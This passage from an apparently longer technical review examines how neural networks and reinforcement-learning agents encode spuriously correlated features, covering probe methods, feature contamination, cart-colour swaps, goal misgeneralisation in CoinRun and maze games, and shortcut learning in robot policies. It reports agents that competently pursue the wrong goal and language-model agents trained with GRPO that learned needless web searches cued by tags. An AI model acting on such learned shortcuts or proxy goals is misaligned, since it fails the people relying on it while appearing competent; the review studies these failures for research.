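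The theory also assumes fixed targets, but an agent's critic has targets that depend on its own changing predictions, and its actor learns only how good its sampled actions were. If the policy follows the background early in training, it chooses the same action for A on green and B on green. Codes that cluster by the chosen action would then lose the information about which object is present.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitate Optimal Policy*, looked for such clusters in the last layer of policies trained on reward. They first used a small grid in which each of four actions was best in equally many states and the agent visited all the states equally often. The activations for states with the same best action converged to a common average, and the averages for different actions moved as far apart in angle as possible. The same happened in a car-racing game but not in Breakout or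 Pong. Zhou and colleagues suggest that incomplete exploration and imbalances between states and actions prevent this clustering in more realistic tasks.

This result supports the idea that similar outputs can shape how a policy represents images, at least under favourable conditions. But mismatched images are rare by definition, so the clustering might fail for them. The study also examined only policies. *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation* (2024) reports clustering by action in networks that learned to copy an expert, which is supervised learning. There appears to be no comparable test of whether a reward-trained value function merges images with equal values.

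### Feature contamination

A neuron can even learn background features that do not help to predict the correct output. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, proved this for a network trained to distinguish two classes. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input

x = Σ_core y zⱼ mⱼ + Σ_background zⱼ mⱼ.

The vectors mⱼ are orthogonal feature directions, and the strengths zⱼ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The label changes the sign of the core features but does not affect the background features, so the background is uncorrelated with the label. At test time, the background strengths lie between −1 and 0.

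The network has one layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative. Each neuron has a fixed output weight that favours one class. Training moves the neuron's input weights towards examples from that class and away from examples from the other, but only when the example activates the neuron.

The core features have opposite signs in the two classes, so updates from both classes push the neuron in the same direction. Their effects on the background are opposite, and cancel if the neuron fires equally often for both classes, as some neurons roughly do at first. But as the neuron learns the core features, it fires more often for its own class and less often for the other. The updates from its own class then dominate, and they also contain the background.

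The table shows this for one core feature and one background feature, both with an average strength of 0.5. In this simplified example, the average is the same whether or not the neuron fires.

| Unit | Fires for its own class | Fires for the other class | Push towards core | Push towards background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, before learning | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| ReLU, during learning | 100% | 10% | 0.275 | 0.225 |
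| ReLU, after learning | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Linear | always active | always active | 0.5 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a sizeable share of the neurons learn both core and background features in this way, despite weight decay. The network's error becomes very small on data like the training data but stays large on the test data. If a neuron gives equal weight to the two features in the table, its average input for its own class is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in training. At test time the background feature becomes negative, so the average falls to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the neuron often fails to activate even though the core feature is present.

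In feature contamination, learning one feature causes a neuron to learn others. A linear network avoids this because its neurons always respond to both classes, so the background updates cancel. Gradient starvation differs in that a strong feature suppresses the learning of another.

The proof requires background features whose average is not zero. The variable b is +1 for green and −1 for blue, so without the correlation it averages zero within each class and adds nothing to the neuron's weights. The result changes if "green" and "blue" are separate features with values of 0 or 1, which is plausible in a network whose earlier layers also use ReLUs. A neuron for object A would then gain weight on both colours, with equal weights at ρ = 0.5. It would respond equally to A on green and on blue, but more weakly to A on purple.

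Feature contamination on its own explains failures with unfamiliar backgrounds better than failures with new combinations of familiar ones. At ρ = 0.95, a neuron that fires only for A receives a push of 0.475 towards green and 0.025 towards blue. This difference comes from the correlation, and a linear network would also learn to distinguish the colours. Contamination also doesn't necessarily produce a merged code, because different neurons may mix the features in different proportions.

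### Evidence from deep networks

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether deep networks fail when they are trained to copy good codes. They started with pretrained image encoders such as CLIP, which learned from a huge collection of captioned images and copes relatively well with unfamiliar kinds of image. They then trained new encoders with the same architecture to reproduce the originals' codes, using six pretrained models and eight datasets. On variants of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the copies closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. The copies did worse on photographs of wild animals and on a dataset of drawings and other image styles.

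Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the gap, because the copies learned from the originals' codes and should have inherited the same correlations. Their argument does not fully rule out spurious correlations, since a new encoder could use a spurious feature of the training images to predict the original's code.

Other results fit their explanation more closely. Neurons in the trained copies responded more selectively to particular classes than those in untrained networks, and they were less selective on unfamiliar images. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced the output also showed that the main object became less important when the style of the image changed. The most direct test added red borders to small photographs, with no relation between the colour and the label. Visualisations of the features in a network trained on these images differed clearly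 in colour from those of a network trained on the originals, so the network had learned something about an irrelevant feature. The visualisations do not show how much this affected its accuracy. None of these experiments tested whether preventing neurons from favouring one class would make the network generalise better.

The same mechanism could operate in a reward-trained policy. In the one-step example, the gradient of expected reward raises the log-odds of A's action on images of A and lowers them on images of B, as training on labels does. A ReLU neuron that fires mainly for A would therefore get most of its updates from images of A, including their backgrounds. A critic learns by regression, and Zhang and colleagues also found contamination in small regression experiments. But their proof does not cover an agent's changing data or the noise in its sampled actions, and there appears to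 be no published test of feature contamination in reinforcement learning.

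## What measurements inside trained networks show

Researchers cannot tell from an agent's choices which of the four codes it has, so they also examine the code itself. They can try to recover each feature from the code, change one feature and see which units respond, map the pixels that influence a unit, or freeze the encoder and train a new output layer. The most detailed results on correlated features come from networks that learned from labels or by reconstructing images, not from reward.

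### Testing the four codes

A *linear probe* is a small model that predicts a feature from a weighted sum of the code's units. The researcher freezes the trained network, records its codes for many images and fits the probe to them. On images with ρ = 0.95, a probe can predict the object with 95% accuracy from a code that contains only the background. Using only mismatched images is no better, because the background then predicts the object perfectly, with the pairing reversed. The images should therefore include all four combinations of object and background in equal numbers.

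In a second test, the researcher compares the codes of two images that differ only in the object or only in the background. The table shows what both tests would find for the four codes of the running example. As before, these numbers were calculated.

| Latent code | Probe accuracy for object | Probe accuracy for background | Units that change with the object | Units that change with the background |
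|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: (o, b) | 100% | 100% | First | Second |
| Mixed: (o + b, o − b) | 100% | 100% | Both | Both |
| Merged: o + b | 75% | 75% | The only unit | The only unit |
| Object suppressed: b | 50% | 100% | None | The only unit |

The probe gives the same result for the separate and mixed codes. The second test distinguishes those two but not mixed units from merged ones, so identifying a merged code requires both tests.

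A *saliency map* shows how much each pixel contributes to a unit's value. With a mixed or merged code, a single unit's map would highlight both the object and the background. Many maps show only the size of each contribution, not its sign, so the maps for o + b and o − b would look the same.

Retraining the output layer on images without the correlation tests how accurately the right action can be predicted from the network's internal code. Suppose an agent follows the background and is right on half of these images. A new output layer raises its accuracy to 100% if the code for the object and background is separate or mixed, and to 75% if it is merged. Accuracy stays at 50% if the code does not contain the object.

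### What probe accuracy leaves out

A high probe score does not show that training produced the representation. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, scrambled two random numbers into 256 values with a fixed nonlinear function and passed these through a small network. When the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly, even without training the network. A wide network computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them is likely to match the feature. Running the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture is therefore a useful comparison.

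Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the prediction in reverse, predicting the code from the two numbers. With 1,024 hidden units, the numbers explained 99% of the code's variance in a network trained with strong weight decay, 78% in one trained without it, and about 20% in an untrained network. The ordinary probe scored close to 100% on all three.

A probe can also recover two features perfectly from a code that has nearly merged them. With the code (o + b, 0.1(o − b)), it can do this by multiplying the second unit by ten. But that unit has only 1% of the code's variance on balanced images, so a small amount of noise would make A on blue and B on green hard to tell apart.

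A linear probe can also score low on a feature that the network encodes. The single unit 2o + b, described earlier, encodes both features, but no single threshold separates green backgrounds from blue ones. A linear probe for the background therefore reaches only 75%, the same as with a merged code.

*LCLA* (2026) reports a similar case in a navigation agent. The agent's encoder predicts the latent code of a teacher that has access to exact geometric information. Linear probes recovered the goal's distance and position perfectly from the teacher's code but hardly at all from the predicted one. Yet when the same output network was given each code, its steering directions matched 84.3% of the time. The predicted code evidently contained information useful for steering that the probes did not detect.

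### Mixed codes in models of images

Träuble and colleagues measured how correlation changes the codes of variational autoencoders. In one set of images, they made an object's size correlate with the viewing angle. The probability of a combination of two factors c₁ and c₂ was proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²),

where α matches the scales of the two factors and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. For each dataset and correlation strength, they used six training methods with six settings and five random seeds each.

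They then scored how hard it was to assign two factors to different units. A higher score means more entanglement. The table gives average scores at the strongest correlation, σ = 0.2.

| Correlated factors | Score for this pair | Median of other pairs | Score for this pair without correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
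| Two joints of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Correlation increased entanglement in all three datasets, but the effect was large only for size and viewing angle. Even for that pair, a weak correlation (σ = 0.7) had little effect, with a score of 0.13.

The codes with strong correlations appeared mixed rather than merged. One unit typically followed the main line of the correlation, as o + b does, and another followed the smaller variation across it, as o − b does. Träuble and colleagues tested the best-scoring model on images with combinations of size and angle that had essentially zero probability in training. The model reconstructed these images correctly, which would not be possible with a merged code. Their codes also extended the grid formed by the training images instead of collapsing onto it.

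Träuble and colleagues used linear regression to predict the true size and angle from the two mixed units, then replaced the units with the predictions. With only 100 labelled images, this repair lowered the average entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. The improvement is further evidence that the units had kept the difference between the factors, since the repair could not have worked otherwise. The repair failed in some other cases, such as when the correlation was spread over more than two units or when a factor was a category with no natural order.

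The training objective helps to explain these results. A variational autoencoder assumes that its units are independent, and Träuble and colleagues proved that under this assumption a model cannot perfectly match the distribution of correlated data with a code that keeps the factors separate. Training on reward requires neither independent units nor the reconstruction of both factors. Träuble and colleagues also trained 1,380 more models on pairs of images that differed in only one factor. These models separated the factors much better, often perfectly, so correlated data alone does not force a network to mix features.

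Features can be easy to tell apart even when individual units respond to several of them. In *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects*, Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024) trained encoders on videos of moving objects. For pairs of frames in which one object had changed, they calculated how much each unit's activation changed and trained a linear classifier to identify the object from these differences. With encoders that had learned to predict the next state, the classifier was right nearly 100% of the time on two simple datasets and about 70% of the time on harder ones. With untrained encoders, it did only slightly better than chance.

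The objects nevertheless shared units, which is possible if each object moves them by different amounts. In the code (2o + b, o + 2b), for example, changing the object moves the units by 4 and 2, while changing the background moves them by 2 and 4. But in the mixed code (o + b, o − b), either change moves both units by 2. This test would score at chance on the mixed code, even though an ordinary probe recovers both features perfectly. A low score is therefore not evidence that the features have merged.

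Shared units may even be useful. In Saanum and colleagues' encoders, the same action, such as pushing a cube along one axis, changed the code in similar ways for different objects. The changes were less similar in encoders with a separate slot for each object. The researchers did not use reward or correlate the objects with each other in these experiments.

### Features that training suppresses

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared image classifiers before and after training to find out whether training adds or removes information. Their images showed shapes with different colours and textures. They trained two standard convolutional networks to recognise one feature (shape, colour or texture) and fitted linear probes for all three.

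When two features predicted the label equally well, probes could recover colour from the trained networks more easily than shape, and shape more easily than texture. In some layers, the harder-to-recover feature was even harder to recover than in an untrained network, although it predicted the label perfectly. The order was the same before training, so a feature's salience may depend partly on how well the random starting weights already represent it.

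Hermann and Lampinen then made one feature determine the label and correlated a second with it. The probability that the second feature matched the first ranged from 0.1, which meant no correlation, to 0.9. After training, the second feature was usually as hard to recover as before, or harder. The strength of the correlation hardly affected how recoverable the second feature was, except at 0.9, where it became slightly easier to recover than before training.

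The second feature in that experiment plays the role of the background, so suppressing it would do no harm. Another experiment produced harmful suppression. A small network received 32 binary inputs. Half contained an easy feature that a weighted sum could detect, and the other half contained a difficult feature that depended on a nonlinear combination of inputs. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network already preferred the easy one even when that feature matched only 80% of the time.

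Probes could reliably recover the difficult feature only from networks that used it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. But probes could recover the value of an individual input with about 80% accuracy, even if the input belonged to a feature that did not predict the label. Networks that did not use the difficult feature had kept some of the raw information but had not combined it into that feature, so a new output layer would not repair an agent with this problem.

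### Features that a classifier encodes but underuses

Other classifiers encode the core feature well but still get mismatched images wrong. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the standard version, 240 of the 4,795 training images are mismatched (5%, as in the running example). The table shows accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, and accuracy on the worse of the two bird types after the background is replaced with plain grey.

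| Share of matched training images | Worst combination, original backgrounds | Worse bird type, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The classifiers recognised the birds almost equally well in all three cases once the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's output for an image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The simple policy's w_o·o + w_b·b is a sum of the same form. With weights (1, 3), such a policy follows the background on every mismatched image, but it is correct on every image when b is set to zero.

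Retraining only the last layer on balanced images raised the worst-group accuracy on this dataset from 74.9% to 92.9%. For recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. These results would be impossible if the network had fully merged the relevant and spurious features into one code, because even the best output layer would then get at least half of one mismatched group wrong.

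These networks had already learned from many other photographs and may have acquired the features for birds and hair from them. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. The bottom half always determined the label. When the digit also matched the label in every training image, the networks used the digit to predict the label and scored 0% on the worst combination of digit and bottom image.

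The outcome then depended on how hard the bottom image was to classify. If it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, a probe fitted on balanced images still identified it with high accuracy. If it showed a car or a truck, the probe did poorly when the correlation was perfect but almost matched the best achievable accuracy when the correlation was 99% or 95%. A few exceptions to the correlation were enough for these networks to learn the harder feature, even if the output layer gave it too little weight.

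The core feature in these images was always right, so a network that had learned the simple digit could still reduce its error by learning the other image. In the 32-input network, where the difficult feature was suppressed, that feature was wrong 10% of the time. An object that always determines the right action is closer to the core feature in these images, although an agent may rarely receive the rewards that would teach it about exceptions to the simpler feature.

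Retraining only the output layer also has limits. Classifiers trained on ordinary photographs often rely on texture when texture and shape conflict, and one such network classified by shape in 21.4% of these cases. Retraining its output layer on images with altered textures raised the share to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%, so part of the preference for texture came from the encoder.

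### Evidence from reward-trained agents

The closest parallel in reinforcement learning is an agent that learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese always lay within a 5-by-5 region in the top right corner. When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes walks past it towards the corner. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent acts competently in a new setting but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for.

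Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had not simply replaced the cheese with the corner as its goal. Its choice depended partly on distance. Three measures of how far the cheese was from the corner and from the point of decision predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese.

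A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of units that covers the whole image. Mini and colleagues looked at the channels' activity and identified 11 that tracked the cheese. They replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from a different maze. The agent's most likely action at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly, but not exclusively, through the position of the cheese.

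This is stronger evidence than a probe, which shows that the information is present but not that the policy uses it. In another test, raising a single activation out of 32,768 often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself had a stronger effect, so the 11 channels are probably not the only ones that guide the agent.

The results show that an agent can encode the core feature, use it to some extent and still follow the spurious one. They are weaker evidence on whether correlated features merge. The cheese could be on any square of the corner region, so the agent had a reason to locate it even in training. The layer also preserves the layout of the image, which makes it easier to represent the cheese separately from the corner. Many control agents instead compress the image into a short code that does not preserve its layout.

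More recent studies have used linear probes on agents to answer other questions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looked for future moves in the activity of an agent playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Each probe read only the activity at one grid square or in the 3-by-3 patch around it, and a comparison tested whether the probes were computing the answer themselves rather than reading it from the agent's activity.

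*SkyNet* (2026) tested whether hidden cards could be predicted from a card-playing agent's internal code, using 44,179 decisions. Predictions from the baseline agent's code were worse than always guessing the average. When training included additional prediction tasks, one version of the code gave predictions modestly better than that guess. This suggests that an agent may keep little information that its training does not require. But the agent never saw the hidden cards, so the baseline may have failed to infer them rather than discarded information about them.

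Dunion and colleagues examined agents that had learned to swing up a pole on a cart while training with the kind of correlation in the running example. They took an encoder trained with SVEA, a version of soft actor-critic that also learns from altered copies of each image, and made a saliency map for each of its 56 units. They used integrated gradients, which multiplies each pixel's difference in brightness from a black image by the average gradient of the unit's value as the image fades in from black.

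Single units of the baseline encoder responded to many parts of the image. An encoder trained with Dunion and colleagues' auxiliary task had units that focused on the pole, whose length helps to distinguish the two builds of the cart. The researchers interpret this as evidence that their method separated features that the baseline had combined.

The maps are weak evidence for that interpretation. They show one image from one task, with no measure of how much the units overlap. There is no map from a baseline agent trained without the correlation, so the broad responses may be normal for this kind of encoder. The correlated features, the cart's build and colour, also occupy the same pixels, so a unit that highlights the pole could encode its length, its colour or both.

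Even a unit that clearly responded to both build and colour might belong to a mixed code. The best evidence that correlation joins two features in a single unit, with nothing else in the code to separate them, comes from small autoencoders with too few dimensions. The claim remains a conjecture for reward-trained agents. A more direct test would fit probes for build and colour to the 56 units, using equal numbers of examples of all four combinations, and compare the results with those from an untrained encoder and from an agent trained without the correlation.

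## What happens when the correlation is removed or reversed

The saliency maps do not establish how the agents encoded colour and build, but the same experiments measured how much return the agents lost when the pairing changed. Dunion and colleagues used four tasks from a standard collection of simulated bodies: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking, spinning an object with a finger, and standing up on a single leg. The two builds of the cart differed in width and pole length, and the second walker had longer thighs and shorter calves than the first.

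As in the running example, build and colour matched in 95% of training episodes. For the test, the researchers lowered this share to 5% or 50%.

### Returns after the pairing changes

The table gives the returns after the change, before any further training. The highest possible return is 1,000, and each number is an average over five training runs with ten test episodes each. The first number in each cell is for the reversed correlation and the second is for no correlation.

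| Agent | Cart and pole | Walker | Finger | One-legged hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA with CMID | 746 / 879 | 794 / 815 | 940 / 953 | 826 / 816 |
| SVEA | 233 / 372 | 461 / 652 | 634 / 680 | 686 / 527 |
| TED | 577 / 667 | 543 / 561 | 755 / 821 | 624 / 643 |
| CURL | 262 / 524 | 286 / 606 | 386 / 562 | 306 / 343 |
| DrQ | 201 / 522 | 417 / 653 | 843 / 872 | 532 / 532 |

DrQ, like SVEA, learns from altered copies of each image, and CURL trains the encoder to give altered copies of the same image similar codes. TED adds to SVEA an auxiliary task that separates features on the assumption that they are independent. CMID, Dunion and colleagues' own auxiliary task, is designed to separate features even if they are correlated.

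Reversing the correlation usually hurt the baselines' performance more than removing it. An agent that relies on colour should show this pattern, because mismatched episodes make up 95% of the reversed test but only half of the test with the correlation removed. On the hopper, however, SVEA did better with the correlation reversed than removed, but the standard errors were about 170 to 180, so the hopper results are weak evidence about this agent.

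The two tests also allow a rough estimate of how well an agent did on each kind of episode. If its return is M on matched episodes and m on mismatched ones, the reversed test measures 0.05M + 0.95m and the uncorrelated test measures 0.5M + 0.5m. For DrQ on the cart task, this gives about 880 on matched episodes and 170 on mismatched ones. DrQ had learned to control the carts in their usual colours but could not do so when the colours were swapped. (The estimate ignores sampling noise. For CMID it gives 1,026 on matched episodes, which is impossible.)

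The same calculation gives SVEA only about 525 on matched episodes and 220 on mismatched ones, so part of its problem arose before the test. When Dunion and colleagues tested the four combinations of cart and colour separately, SVEA had not learned to control any of them optimally, and it did worst on the two rare ones. Many of the baselines also fell short of the best possible return in training. Dunion and colleagues argue that the correlation itself makes learning harder, because the agent needs a different policy for each build and cannot depend on colour to tell the builds apart.

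CMID improved SVEA's training returns on all four tasks, so generalisation alone does not explain its advantage at test time. Dunion and colleagues report that CMID increased SVEA's test returns by 77% on average, which matches the mean of the eight gains in the table. However, the two gains for the cart, 220% and 137%, make up more than half of the total, and the median gain is about 52%.

Dunion and colleagues predicted that training for independent features combines correlated ones into a single feature. If that did extra damage, TED, which trains for independent features, should do worse than SVEA. It did better in six of the eight comparisons, though some of the differences are small compared with the standard errors. TED did worse than CMID every time.

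The agents then continued training with the new pairing. Some baselines eventually caught up with CMID, while others never recovered a good policy, even though the combinations that had been rare were now common. These failures could be due to self-trapping, in which a policy rarely tries the action it needs to learn, or to a loss of the ability to learn after long training. The experiment does not distinguish between the two.

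On the cart task, Dunion and colleagues also trained agents with the usual pairing in 70%, 80%, 90% and 99% of episodes, then tested them with the pairing reversed. SVEA's test returns fell as the training correlation became stronger. CMID's stayed high until 99%, when they dropped but remained above SVEA's. The results held when the researchers converted every image to greyscale, probably because blue and green still differ in brightness.

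A further test, a diversity shift, used 216 colours that the agents had not seen in training. SVEA's average return on the cart task was 220, compared with 692 with CMID. On each agent's best colour, the returns were 589 and 834, and on its worst they were 166 and 379. SVEA therefore did about as badly with new colours as with the reversed pairing. Its policy may have been sensitive to colour in general. Only results from agents trained on uncorrelated colours would show how much of that sensitivity came from the correlation.

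### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

A low return can mean that an agent no longer does anything useful, or that it competently does the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat these as different failures and give a formal test for telling them apart. The test compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is p_agt(τ), the average probability of the path among agents that each pursue some goal. The other is p_dev(τ), its average probability among arbitrary policies that need not have a goal. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward and

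p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

Langosco and colleagues tried this on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. A path that went straight to where the goal had been in training had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it crossed a memorised route. However, the test requires a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

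The agents with the swapped cart colours probably belong to the first category. Colour indicated how the cart should move, so relying on it led to poor control, and the agents showed no sign of pursuing a different goal. In other tasks, the spurious feature indicates where the agent should go, and an agent that relies on it can fail even if it keeps all its skills.

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often without collecting the coin.

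The coin still had some influence on the agents. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it could not see it and picked it up only by accident. The trained agents missed it less often than that, even when the coin had always been at the end during training.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. In Dunion and colleagues' experiments, most agents did badly even though 5% of episodes had the unusual pairing. Two differences between the tasks may explain this. An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a misplaced coin and receive the full reward, so successes on the exceptions are less rare than in the object and background example. The agent can also use the same running and jumping skills wherever the coin is, whereas it must control a cart in the wrong colour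 correctly throughout the episode.

The policy learned to move right, while the value function learned to assign high value to the place where the coin used to be. Using 950 images from various stages of the levels, Langosco and colleagues found that the predicted return was much higher at the end of a level, but that the presence of a coin made no significant difference. When they let agents pass through the wall at the end, the agents did so in all 114 cases in which they reached it, although the predicted return was highest just before the wall. The policy and value function used the same convolutional encoder, so networks that share an encoder can still rely on different features of the image.

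In a maze game, agents trained with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training made this less common, but agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues' maze agent was trained with a region of intermediate size.

In a second maze experiment, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek later re-examined, the agents chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 cases, excluding those where the line blocked the way. Since the lines were often invisible, this result is poor evidence of a general preference for colour over shape.

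In a third game, agents had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Some also tried to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what they had already collected. Collecting keys, the spurious goal, was a step towards opening chests. It also gives an agent something to pursue more often than opening chests does, which may make it easier to learn.

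### Needless searches by language-model agents

For their tool-use experiments, Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model for 30 steps with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The algorithm sampled eight answers to each question and reinforced those whose reward was above the group's average.

Three cues were attached to factual questions: the web-index tag described earlier, a tag marking a reference, and an instruction to put the final answer between two markers. The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to the rate of searching on mathematics questions, first for advanced problems and then for school problems.

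| Cue | Trained without the cue | Trained with the cue | Trained with the cue and a penalty for needless tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | −0.3 / 1.4 | 19.9 / 39.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Reference tag | 1.0 / 1.4 | 7.7 / 20.1 | 0.2 / 0.1 |
| Answer instruction | 1.5 / 1.8 | 21.7 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.3 |

Agents trained without the cue serve as a control, because a language model might respond to such tags before any reinforcement learning. The cues had almost no effect on these agents, so most of the effect in the other agents must have come from training on the correlation.

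Accuracy sometimes fell when the agent searched needlessly. With the web-index tag, the agent searched on two fifths of school problems, but its accuracy on school problems fell only slightly, from 84.4% to 83.0%. With the answer instruction, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%. The same instruction lowered the untrained model's accuracy by only one point.

The code-like tags had little effect with either kind of question. When they accompanied mathematics questions in training, they increased Python use on factual questions by at most 5.2 points, and the tag with the largest increase also added 4.1 points in an agent trained without it.

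Yang and colleagues also tested the remaining combination, search-like tags on mathematics questions, and found that Python use changed by between −1.2 and 2.2 points. A strong shortcut therefore appeared only when the agent had learned the task and the cue already suggested the tool, although each result comes from a single training run.

Another set of runs varied how often the answer instruction appeared with factual questions instead of mathematics questions. At 80%, the instruction still added 11.7 points to searches on advanced problems and 8.4 on school problems. At 70%, it added nothing to either. The exact threshold is uncertain because there was only one run at each strength, but the shortcut clearly persisted despite far more exceptions than the one in CoinRun. This is probably because an agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, while an agent that searches unnecessarily usually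 gets the same reward as one that doesn't.

The penalty in the last column of the table makes these two cases different. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question, and every unnecessary call cost 0.5, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer:

r = r_task − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls).

This almost eliminated the effect of the cues, and accuracy with the cue present rose in every case. The figures cover only mathematics questions, where the agent should not search, so they do not show whether it still searched when it needed to.

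### Pong with a lazy opponent

Changing how the opponent behaves in Pong can expose agents that follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on the normal game and then tested them against a "lazy" opponent that stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. This removes the correlation between the ball and the opponent when the agent has to position its own paddle. Another version of the game made the opponent invisible.

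The study compared six kinds of input. Some agents saw ordinary greyscale images, and others saw images in which a program had removed the background or replaced objects with plain boxes. The last group received only a list of numbers describing each object, such as its position. Scores range from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21, when it wins every point.

| Input | Normal game | Lazy opponent | Invisible opponent |
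|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale images | 21 | −4.38 | – |
| Objects without the background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Objects as white boxes | 21 | 11.25 | 21 |
| Boxes coloured by type of object | 21 | 8.25 | 21 |
| A separate image for each type of object | 21 | 12.44 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.88 |

All six kinds of agent played the normal game perfectly, so their training scores did not show these differences. Blüml and colleagues cite earlier work in which deep agents did just as well when they trained on the altered versions, so the lazy opponent does not make the game too hard.

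The agents that received a list of properties failed completely, even though the ball and the opponent's paddle had separate numbers in their input. Their policies appear to have relied on the wrong numbers. The comparison with the agents that received images is not entirely clean, because the list covered two frames of the game and the images covered four.

Removing the background helped even though the opponent's paddle remained visible. Blüml and colleagues suggest that masking and the convolutional network's focus on nearby pixels together lead agents to rely on the ball, which physically touches their paddle. A related explanation is that the ball is tiny and may be easier for a network to detect on an empty background. The result varied a lot between runs for some inputs, and there were only three seeds per input.

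Masking can also remove a feature that the agent needs. In River Raid, where the player flies along a river, agents scored about 8,000 whether or not they could see the river, apparently because they had learned its course by playing. When Blüml and colleagues changed the river, agents that could see it still scored 6,689, and the others scored between 2,705 and 2,932. Across the games they tested, masking protected agents against changes in appearance much better than against changes in the rules.

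### Robots that learned from demonstrations

Similar failures occur in robot policies trained without rewards. These policies learned to reproduce the movements in recorded demonstrations, so they had a correct action for every training image. Many are vision-language-action models, which produce movements from camera images and a written instruction.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a can of cola, a task that appears only in a different part of the collection. Each laboratory had its own scenes and tasks, so the policies could largely identify the task from the look of the scene, without using the instruction.

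Xing and colleagues then created such a correlation on purpose. In simulation, they paired one range of camera angles with one set of object positions and instructions, and a second range with a second set. They tested the policies with the pairings crossed. Policies that relied entirely on the camera angle never succeeded in these tests. More variety within each half of the data, or smaller differences between the halves, reduced this reliance. But when each task had its own camera angle, increasing the number of angles from 2 to 10 reduced success on the crossed pairings to zero.

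A formula from the same study helps to explain why variety within each half matters. Let u stand for the features that determine the task and v for the irrelevant ones. If the two halves are equally large, share no values of u or v, and contain no correlation within themselves, the normalised mutual information between u and v is

Ī(u, v) = 4/(C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two halves, in bits. With one task and one camera angle in each half, C is 0 and Ī is 1, as in the object and background example at ρ = 1. With two equally likely tasks and two equally likely angles in each half, C is 4 and Ī is 0.5. The angle still shows which half an image comes from, but it no longer shows which of the two tasks to perform. The policy has to read the instruction for that.

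In a test on a real robot arm, a policy trained on two objects, each filmed from a different angle, succeeded in 20% of trials when the angles were swapped. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, raised success to 75% and eliminated the tendency to perform the wrong task. Adding computer-generated images of the original scenes from the opposite angle raised success from 20% to 55%. The demonstrations with the third object never showed the first two objects from swapped angles, so a policy can learn to ignore an irrelevant feature without seeing exceptions for every object.

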